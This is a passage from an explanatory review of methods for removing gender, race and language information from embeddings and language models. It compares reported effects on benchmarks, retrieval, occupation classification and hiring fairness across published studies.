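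Kresin and colleagues used both measures in a small June 2026 study of GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They deleted more and more principal components of the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she". The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the differences, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for over 93%.

Deleting the first component brought direct bias (the average position of neutral words along the gender direction) close to zero in all three embeddings. This is nearly guaranteed by definition if the first component and the gender direction are almost the same. Deleting further components hardly changed direct bias, but displacement kept rising and neighbour stability declined overall. WEAT scores changed irregularly and sometimes rose as more components were deleted. A later component may separate career words from family words for reasons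 unrelated to gender, so deleting it could raise or lower the score.

Displacement can't fall when a projection deletes more directions, so its steady rise is not evidence of harm. The drop in neighbour stability is more informative, but the published curves are normalised, so they don't show whether users would notice it. The study also ran no downstream tasks and did not compare its deletions with random ones. Its results are a good reason to stop after one component if direct bias is the only concern, but they don't show how much would be lost by removing more.

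### Why benchmark scores barely change

Word similarity benchmarks compare the cosines between word vectors with people's ratings of the words' similarity. Analogy benchmarks count how often vector arithmetic gives the right fourth word in an analogy. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran two similarity benchmarks, RG and WS, and one analogy benchmark on their word2vec embedding before and after debiasing.

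| | RG | WS | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

They conclude that debiasing does not degrade performance. These scores support that conclusion on average and rule out general damage to the embedding, but they would look much the same if debiasing had badly damaged a few dozen words.

Deleting one direction changes most words little. The similarity of two typical occupations barely changes, and words unrelated to gender may move even less. The analogy benchmark tests grammar, with questions like "good is to better as rough is to what?", which have little to do with gender.

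The scoring also hides individual failures. Similarity benchmarks usually use a rank correlation, which compares the order of the pairs by cosine with their order by human rating. The full WS benchmark has 353 pairs. If one pair that the embedding had ranked correctly dropped 250 places, the correlation would fall by about

6 × 250² / 353³ = 0.0085

or less than one point on the scale of the table. Equalising "grandfather" with "grandmother" deletes the legal sense of "to grandfather", and a benchmark can only register that if one of its questions depends on it.

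Tests aimed at the words at risk are more useful. Of the 150 original she–he analogies, 72 were judged appropriate by at least half of the crowd workers who rated them, and the number was similar after hard debiasing. Pairs such as ovarian cancer–prostate cancer remained. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Users can write a similar test for their own application by listing which distinctions to keep and which to remove.

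### Accuracy on the intended task

The next measurement is the accuracy of a classifier retrained on the altered vectors for the embeddings' intended task. This accuracy means little without a measure of the remaining leakage, so Akbari and colleagues plotted the two against each other. Saillenfest and Lemberger's results for tweets, where the attribute was race and the task was sentiment classification, show the problem. All figures are percentages.

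| Method | Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| LEACE | 84.5 | 75.7 |
| LEOPARD, 200 of 300 directions kept | 84.8 | 75.2 |
| LEOPARD, 100 directions kept | 78.9 | 74.4 |
| LEOPARD, 75 directions kept | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM, two-stage version | 53.0 | 65.8 |

Someone who compared the methods only by sentiment accuracy, in the right-hand column, would choose the wrong one. LEACE barely lowered sentiment accuracy, but a nonlinear probe could still predict race nearly as well as before. LEOPARD with 75 directions and KRaM lowered sentiment accuracy by about the same amount, yet KRaM hid far more information about race. The two-stage version of KRaM lowered race accuracy by only another 0.7 points, while sentiment accuracy fell by eight more.

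### Removing part of a direction

If full removal costs too much, a user can subtract only part of the gender component. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, did this with Japanese nouns from a word2vec model trained on Wikipedia. They added a dial θ to hard debiasing:

new v = v − θ (v · g) g

At θ = 0 nothing changes, and at θ = 1 the whole component is removed. θ was set separately for words about politics, science, business, sports and entertainment.

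The damage was measured by matching each altered vector to the closest original word, which a BERT-based classifier then assigned to one of the five categories. Accuracy fell from 94.9% before debiasing to 85.5% with θ = 1 everywhere. It fell most for politics and science, and many political words were classified as entertainment.

They then looked for the θ that balanced accuracy against bias in each category, measuring bias as the difference in similarity to male and female words. They settled on 0.7 for politics and business, 0.8 for science, and 0.9 for sports and entertainment. With these settings, accuracy recovered to 93.3%. They appear to have chosen the settings on the same words they used for the final score, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new words.

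Accuracy stayed almost flat when θ for politics alone varied between 0.1 and 0.7. The test itself may explain this. An altered vector keeps its original word, and therefore its category, until it has moved at least halfway to another word. The test detects no damage from smaller shifts, although they might worsen the results of a search engine that ranks words by cosine.

Partial removal, like the blended projection Shao and colleagues suggested, doesn't hide gender from a newly trained classifier, so a new CV screener could still detect it.

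### Deleting random directions for comparison

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared deleting an attribute's directions with deleting the same number of random directions. This separated the effect of losing the attribute from the effect of losing many directions.

"Amnesic Probing" tests which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words. It removes one property at a time from BERT's final vectors with INLP, then measures how often BERT still predicts the right word. The input words were visible, so accuracy before removal was about 94%. As a control, the study gave the correct labels for the removed property back to the model and retrained its last step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage. The table shows word prediction accuracy in percent.

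| Property removed | Directions deleted, of 768 | After removal | After random deletion | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Basic parts of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing information about basic parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, and deleting random directions would explain only about four of those. For grammatical relations, random deletion did nearly as much damage as INLP, and supplying the labels again did not restore accuracy. Most of that loss probably came from the number of directions deleted, 738, rather than from the information they contained.

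Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of these experiments. Deleting random directions did more damage than INLP did, for both grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech. But the control was hardly fair, because for grammatical relations they applied 779 random projections to vectors of 768 numbers, which is enough to delete everything. INLP's own directions must have overlapped, or it would have deleted everything too. A fair control should match the number of independent directions a method deletes, which can be lower than the number of projections it applies.

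The comparison was much clearer for methods that delete less. To remove detailed parts of speech, Mean Projection and LEACE each deleted 45 directions. Accuracy fell to 65.4% with Mean Projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while deleting 45 random directions left it at about 94%. Adding the part-of-speech labels back raised accuracy to nearly 97% for both methods. Here the loss comes from removing part-of-speech information, or something closely tied to it, so another method that removes this information as thoroughly is unlikely to avoid the loss.

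It is better to repeat a random-direction control over several draws and report the range, because a single draw could reverse the conclusion. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, accuracy could match the full model's or fall far below it, depending on the draw. Random directions also tend to hold less variance than the ones a removal method picks, so a stricter control would use random directions whose removal moves the vectors as far as the method does.

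### Tests on unrelated tasks

People often reuse embeddings for purposes the removal was not designed for. Fan and colleagues tested whether this causes problems. They fitted one LEACE eraser to remove the difference between congressional bills and newspapers, and another to remove the difference between LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries of court cases. They then applied each eraser to new texts embedded with two encoders, MiniLM and E5-base-v2.

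The new texts came from MTEB, a standard collection of tests for text embeddings. They covered five legal search tasks, three news search tasks and eight tasks that compare sentence similarity with human ratings. Fan and colleagues also tried deleting the first principal component of the original data instead of using LEACE.

The table shows nDCG@10 averaged over the five legal search tasks and multiplied by 100. The score is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

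| Encoder | Original | LEACE, bills eraser | LEACE, court eraser | First component, bills | First component, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| E5-base-v2 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

LEACE caused no real loss. None of the 16 task scores fell by more than 0.9 points. Two were near or below zero to begin with, so they couldn't have shown much damage, but the other 14 are convincing evidence.

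The result is also not very surprising, because telling two sources apart takes only one direction, so each eraser deleted one direction out of 384 or 768. If all the documents in a legal search task come from similar sources, they have similar positions along that direction, and deleting it hardly changes their ranking. The test supports reusing an eraser for two sources, but it doesn't show that an eraser for dozens of sources, which deletes many more directions, is equally harmless.

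The collapse after deleting the first component is harder to believe, and a fault in how the deletion was applied to the new texts seems a likelier explanation than the loss of one direction. On one task, E5-base-v2 fell from 91.5 to 1.2 or less. If the other 767 directions were useless for search, the original ranking would have depended on a single number per document. Every query would have produced the same order of documents, or its reverse, and no such ranking could score 91.5. On the court summaries themselves, deleting the first component worked about as well as LEACE for the E5 models.

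In *LangSAE Editing*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested All-but-the-Top on a search through passages in ten languages. The method subtracts the average vector and deletes the leading components. It barely changed the average nDCG@20, which went from 53.6 to 53.9.

But that average hides losses in seven of the ten languages. Scores for Chinese queries rose from 34.0 to 41.8, while those for Arabic queries fell from 48.5 to 41.9, so the average would have badly misled a company serving Arabic speakers.

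Kim and colleagues also ran a control for their own method, which rebuilds embeddings instead of projecting them. The method passes each embedding through a sparse autoencoder, switches off the features that fire for particular languages, and reconstructs the vector. Reconstruction alone could change the results, so they tested it with every feature left on. The score was 54.1 with all features on and 65.3 with the language features off, so nearly all of the gain came from switching off those features.

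### Mixed results in multilingual search

Fan and colleagues got large gains from removing language information, but *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from using LEACE as a baseline for three search models.

They used two collections. In CLEF, the task is to find relevant documents for 133 English queries among 241,000 documents in French, German and Italian. In LAReQA, the task is to find answers to questions in 11 languages from a pool of answers in the same languages, and each question has a correct answer in every language. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the percentage of texts whose language a linear classifier could identify from the original embeddings.

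| Model | CLEF, before | CLEF, LEACE | LAReQA, before | LAReQA, LEACE | Language identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | 34.6 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 97.9 |
| mContriever | 46.1 | 48.8 | 37.3 | 44.2 | 98.0 |
| LaBSE | 44.2 | 44.6 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 81.6 |

LAReQA also matches questions with answers, and two of the three models gained seven points on it, so Fan and colleagues' suggestion that short queries are the problem can't be a full explanation.

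A better explanation for CLEF is that none of its documents are in the language of the query. Much of the harm from language comes from documents that rank highly just because they share the query's language. When Kim and colleagues tested Chinese queries with the encoder multilingual E5-large, the top 20 results included an average of 17.0 wrong documents in Chinese and only 0.4 in the other nine languages combined. After they removed language, the averages were 5.3 and 7.9. LAReQA and the Swiss court rulings both contain wrong documents in the query's language. In CLEF, language information can only favour documents in one foreign language over those in another, so there is less to gain from removing it.

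LaBSE, by contrast, had been trained on millions of translated sentence pairs, which had already brought its embeddings of different languages closer together, as the lower figure in the last column suggests. There was less language information to remove, but LEACE still had to delete up to ten directions because there were 11 languages. When removal brings little benefit, even a small loss of content can make search slightly worse.

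The measured loss also depends on the metric. For mDPR on CLEF, nDCG@10 did not change, but mean average precision, which takes the whole ranking into account, fell from 20.2 to 18.9.

The loss with LaBSE seems avoidable even when language is removed. Huang and colleagues also trained the search models with a penalty on any correlation between embeddings and language. This improved all three models on both collections and raised LaBSE's score on LAReQA to 65.2. Training can rearrange the remaining information to suit search, which a projection fitted afterwards can't do, but every document must then be re-embedded.

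### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Developers can reduce stereotypes by training the language model further instead of altering finished embeddings. This changes the whole model, so it can cause damage well beyond a few directions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, studied the damage in BERT and Llama-3.2-1B. They swapped the genders in news texts, so that a cardiologist who had been "he" became "she". They trained the models on these texts and, for comparison, on the originals and on texts with no gendered words.

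They tracked three measures during training. The first was the stereotype score from the StereoSet test, where 50 means the model prefers stereotypes no more than their opposites. The second was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise indicates that the model has lost some of what it had learned. The third was accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences.

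Training BERT further on the swapped texts caused about as much forgetting as training it on the original texts, and sentiment accuracy was similar. The original texts serve as a control, as random directions do for a projection. Since both did about the same damage, the damage came from the extra training and not from unlearning stereotypes. Training on texts without gendered words caused more forgetting and lower sentiment accuracy, and both got worse with more text.

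Training on those texts also brought the stereotype score to 50, although they contained nothing about gender. A model can therefore look fairer simply because it has lost much of what it learned. With longer training, BERT even tended towards the opposite stereotypes.

Two common remedies for forgetting did not help. Adding more general text made it worse. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions made little difference in BERT. In Llama, the penalty stopped the model from becoming less stereotyped, and perplexity still rose from 19 to 40.

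The link between forgetting and task accuracy was weaker in Llama, where the three kinds of text gave similar results. The study allowed up to 400 passes through the training data, which probably causes more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning does. It measured only one downstream task.

Less damage seems possible. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, also trained BERT and similar models on texts with the genders swapped. Their measure of BERT's preference between "he" and "she" for people in various professions fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and they report no loss on downstream tasks.

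## Whether removal makes decisions fairer

Bias in an embedding harms people only through the systems that use the embedding. Researchers therefore distinguish intrinsic bias, measured in the vectors, from extrinsic bias, a difference in how a finished system treats groups. Reducing intrinsic bias sometimes makes outcomes slightly more equal, but it can also make them less equal.

### Equal recognition and equal selection

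Suppose a classifier looks for surgeons among 100 men and 100 women. Forty of the men and ten of the women are surgeons, and the classifier recognises 32 of the men and 6 of the women. Its true positive rate, the share of actual surgeons it recognises, is 80% for men and 60% for women, a gap of 20 percentage points. For any occupation y:

gap(y) = |P(prediction is y | man, occupation y) − P(prediction is y | woman, occupation y)|

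Demographic parity, also called equal selection rates, is a different standard that requires the classifier to label the same share of all men and all women as surgeons, whether or not the labels are correct. If the classifier also mislabels three men and four women as surgeons, it selects 35% of the men and 10% of the women.

Recognising two more female surgeons would close the gap in true positive rates, but the classifier would still select only 12% of the women. To select 35% of them, it would have to wrongly label at least 25 women as surgeons. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the error rate comes from requiring equal selection rates. Equal true positive rates don't require any errors, because a perfect classifier achieves them.

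Removal can bring selection rates closer together while widening the gap in true positive rates. In the earlier example with surgeons and nurses, LEACE narrowed the difference between men's and women's selection rates but opened a gap of about 24 points in true positive rates, in women's favour. LEACE equalises the average embeddings of all men and all women, whereas the gap in true positive rates compares men and women in the same profession.

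When a study covers many occupations, researchers combine the gaps into one figure. Some take the average and others the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. For gaps of 2 and 14 points, the average is 8 and the root mean square is 10, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The standard test of outcomes comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 English biographies from the web. Each biography opens with a sentence that names the person's occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The classifier had to predict which of 28 occupations the person held from the rest of the text. The dataset takes each person's gender from the pronouns, so it covers only men and women.

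The simplest of their three classifiers, which used only the list of words in each biography, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it recognised:

0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter who searched for surgeons with this classifier would therefore see a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession has. Searching that pool again, with the same recognition rates, would lower the share to about 9%. Across occupations, the gap in women's favour correlated with the share of women in the occupation at 0.82 to 0.86 for all three classifiers.

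De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles. The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74. Classifiers still predicted gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The words most predictive of gender included "women", "husband" and "mother".

They also swapped the gendered words in each biography, changing "she" to "he", for example. This changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions, depending on the classifier. Most predictions stayed the same, so the gaps may have other causes too. Men and women in the same occupation may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things. If most surgeons in the training data write about heart operations, a classifier may fail to recognise a surgeon who writes about breast reconstruction,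 even if it cannot detect her gender.

### What projection does to the gap

Holstege and colleagues applied three linear methods to BERT embeddings of the full set of biographies. They tested each method with the original profession classifier and with one retrained on the altered embeddings. Accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points, and both are averages over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy, original classifier | Gap, original classifier | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
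|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 14.2 | 81.6 | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4 | 13.3 | 81.5 | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1 | 12.1 | 81.6 | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1 | 12.4 | 81.6 | 13.3 |

LEACE and SPLICE barely reduced accuracy, but they also left most of the gap in place. Retraining undid about half of the improvement, perhaps because the new classifier learned to use other clues to gender.

In the comparison by Shao and colleagues, INLP narrowed the gap by 15 points but lowered accuracy by 11 points. INLP deletes more directions, and those directions may also be more relevant to the gap. When each round's classifier is trained on people from only one profession, as in *Null It Out*, INLP deletes differences between men and women doing the same job, which are the differences that can produce a gap in true positive rates.

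SPLICE has a clearer advantage when gender and profession are strongly linked. Holstege and colleagues reduced the task to telling professors from everyone else and varied the strength of the link in the training data. In the most extreme version, 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. The test data had no link, so a classifier that relied on gender would do badly on female professors and on men in other jobs.

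At that extreme, LEACE kept 7% of the embeddings' squared covariance with profession, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLICE keeps all of it by design. As the link grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed the other two, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. This advantage depended on penalizing large weights in the retrained classifier, and it disappeared when the penalty was very weak, as their theorem predicts.

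Converting embeddings from one gender to the other is a stronger intervention than deleting gender, but it still leaves a gap between the groups. Simai and colleagues used their autoencoder to convert the embeddings of women's biographies into men's, then gave them to a profession classifier trained on the original embeddings. With BERT, a gender classifier labelled 99.9% of the converted embeddings as men's, and profession accuracy was 78.2%. The gap between the original gender groups was still 10.5 points with BERT, 11.0 with DeepSeek-7B and 9.7 with Llama-3.2-1B.

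If the profession classifiers had treated women differently only because they could detect gender, a perfect conversion would have closed the gap. The remaining gap may come from traces of gender that the conversion left and the gender classifier missed, but it is at least as likely to come from differences in what men and women write about their work.

The same autoencoder came closer to equal outcomes on tweets, where the attribute was race and the task was predicting sentiment. Accuracy was roughly 69% when predicted sentiment differed by about 3 points between the groups, and roughly 70% when true positive rates differed by about 4 points. Simai and colleagues still warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", because the attribute can be entangled with the task and incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection.

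### Debiasing that widened the gap

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained the same neural network on several versions of GloVe. They found that hard debiasing, the word-pair method from 2016, made outcomes on the biographies less equal.

| Input | Occupation accuracy, % | Average gap, points | Gender predictable from the network, % |
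|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8 | 9.1 | 86 |
| Names, pronouns and other gendered words deleted | 80.4 | 7.0 | 68 |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7 | 11.9 | 88 |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7 | 6.9 | 66 |

The last column shows how often a simple classifier could predict gender from the network's representation of a biography. Hard debiasing slightly increased this figure because it removes the gender component from neutral words but keeps it in words like "she" and "actress".

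About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, but their small gender components partly mask the signal from the gendered words. Suppose a biography has 100 words, and its five gendered words each have a component of 0.3 towards the correct gender. Together they shift the biography's average by 0.015. If the neutral words shift it by 0.02 the other way, the average points to the wrong gender. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' gender components to zero, so only the correct shift of 0.015 remains.

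Strong debiasing treats every word as neutral, deleting the gender direction from the whole vocabulary. It then gives both words in each gendered pair, such as "he" and "she", the same vector. This narrowed the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy.

Prost and colleagues also tested each of these two steps alone. Giving paired words the same vector narrowed the gap from 9.1 to 8.0 points. Deleting the direction from every word widened it to 10.3, presumably because "he" and "she" still differed in other directions. They don't report how much the gap varies between training runs, so a one-point difference may be partly chance. The rise from 9.1 to 11.9 is harder to dismiss as chance, especially since they found a mechanism that explains it.

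### Does a lower WEAT score predict fairer systems?

Many debiasing papers report a lower score on WEAT, the word association test, as evidence of progress. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a lower score corresponds to less bias in the systems that use the embeddings.

To get embeddings with many levels of bias, the study used two methods to reduce or increase it. One method changed the training text, removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to reduce bias or sentences like "She was a talented analyst" to increase it. The other moved words in finished embeddings, for example bringing "she" closer to "analyst". The study then trained a system on each set of embeddings and compared the system's bias with the embeddings' WEAT score.

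The tasks were coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and detecting hate speech in English and in Spanish. The coreference test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". Bias on this task is the drop in performance when "she" replaces "he" and refers to the physician.

WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with bias across the tasks. They correlated moderately with coreference bias for word2vec but not for fastText. In English hate speech detection, they showed no overall correlation with bias. In Spanish, they showed no positive correlation, whether the target was women or migrants.

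The choice of embedding method could reverse the bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, the English detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that developers should test applications directly, though they still consider WEAT a good way for social scientists to describe a text. Their study provides less evidence about projection. They left out hard debiasing because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing the systems' behaviour, but they did not test this.

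### Wrong words, wrong target or wrong labels

WEAT may have failed because it tested the wrong words. Its standard word lists compare careers with family, or mathematics and science with art, while WinoBias is about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the coreference test with lists of stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs and pronouns taken from WinoBias, using 45 embeddings for each comparison.

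WEAT correlated with coreference bias at 0.83 to 0.91 with the matched lists, but only at −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists. However, Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists, expanded with similar words, to change the bias of the embeddings. The high correlations therefore come from adjusting the same words that WinoBias tests, and predicting how a system will treat unadjusted words is harder.

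Even with matched lists, WEAT correlated poorly with gender and racial bias in hate speech detection, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.33. This is probably because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so a detector has to use more than the positions of individual words in the embedding. Even for coreference, F1 differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped sentences and their opposites when the WEAT score was zero. A well-chosen WEAT can show whether a change helped, but it can't establish that a system is fair.

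Another reply is that removal often targets the wrong thing. TC-LEACE, which works within each task label, seems better suited than LEACE to equalizing true positive rates, but its effect on the gaps in biographies is still unknown.

Biased labels cause a different problem, because a classifier retrained after removal learns from them again. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job, but past managers approved all 50 qualified men and only 30 of the qualified women. If those decisions are used as the labels, a screener that reproduces them perfectly has no gap in true positive rates between men and women, but it still rejects 40% of the qualified women.

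Removing gender from the embeddings helps only if the screener can't reproduce the managers' preference from other clues, such as hobbies or a career break. If the embeddings were fully independent of gender, the screener would have to select equal shares of men and women. Equal shares would be right in this example, but measured accuracy would fall because the labels used to measure it are wrong. Biased labels can't explain the gaps in *Bias in Bios*, where the labels are people's own stated occupations.

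### Changing the data or the decision instead

Deleting names and gendered words from the text is the simplest alternative to altering embeddings. In the experiment by Prost and colleagues, it narrowed the gap as much as strong debiasing did, but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 0.1. Deleting "she" removes the whole word from the network's input, while strong debiasing keeps the information that the word is a pronoun.

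Developers can also change the classifier's training data. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) describes two ways. The first adds a copy of each text with male and female words swapped, which breaks the link between those words and the label. Swapping can't break the link between gender and words such as "football", which have no male or female counterpart. The second trains the classifier on a larger, less biased collection before the biased one, so that it is less likely to pick up accidental patterns from a small dataset.

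Balancing the text used to train the embeddings is less direct. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this for English hate speech, the difference in recall (the true positive rate) tended to move in the opposite direction from WEAT.

Adjusting the decision rule changes outcomes directly. Suppose the classifier from the first example gives everyone a score and labels those above 0.5 as surgeons. It misses four of the ten female surgeons, whose scores are 0.46, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.20. Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.4 raises their true positive rate from 60% to 80%, the same as men's. However, it also mislabels any women who aren't surgeons but score between 0.4 and 0.5.

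Using a different cut-off for each gender needs no change to the embeddings and works whatever caused the gap. But the employer must know each applicant's gender when making the decision, and must have reliable labels to set the cut-offs. US law also prohibits employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. Once fitted, a projection needs neither the applicant's gender nor labels, so an employer may prefer it even if it closes less of the gap.

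### Hiring tests on current models

Text-embedding models can rank CVs without a classifier by comparing each CV's vector with the job description's. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested this with over 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. They added names associated with Black or White men or women to the CVs and compared how often each group ranked near the top.

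The rankings significantly favoured White-associated names in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. They favoured men's names in 52% and women's in 11%. These percentages measure how often a bias appeared, not its size. Equal selection rates are the right standard here because the groups' CVs differed only in the names.

Deleting directions inside a generative language model can also change its output, though not always as intended. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for how male its stereotype is and another for how male the word is by definition, as with "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he".

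| Method | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three methods removed the stereotype's influence and slightly reversed it. SAL also weakened the model's use of definitional gender, while SPLICE exaggerated it. Applying SPLICE to the last nine layers instead of only the last one raised the definitional figure to 78. Preserving a covariance in the vectors evidently does not preserve a model's behaviour.

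*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested this kind of removal on hiring decisions. Commercial and open models were asked whether to interview candidates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the reverse of the bias in the CV rankings.

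One method uses a simple synthetic dataset to find directions for race and gender, then fixes every candidate's position along them at a neutral value while the model runs. The differences usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, and the models kept most of their general performance. The method requires access to a model's internal vectors, so a company that uses a commercial model through its public interface can't apply it.

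This result is much better than what linear removal achieved on the biographies, and the design of the tests probably explains much of the difference. The hiring tests varied signals of race and gender while keeping qualifications the same, so only those signals could make a model treat the groups differently. Men's and women's real biographies also differ in content, and a projection that hides gender doesn't make a classifier equally good at recognising men's and women's careers.
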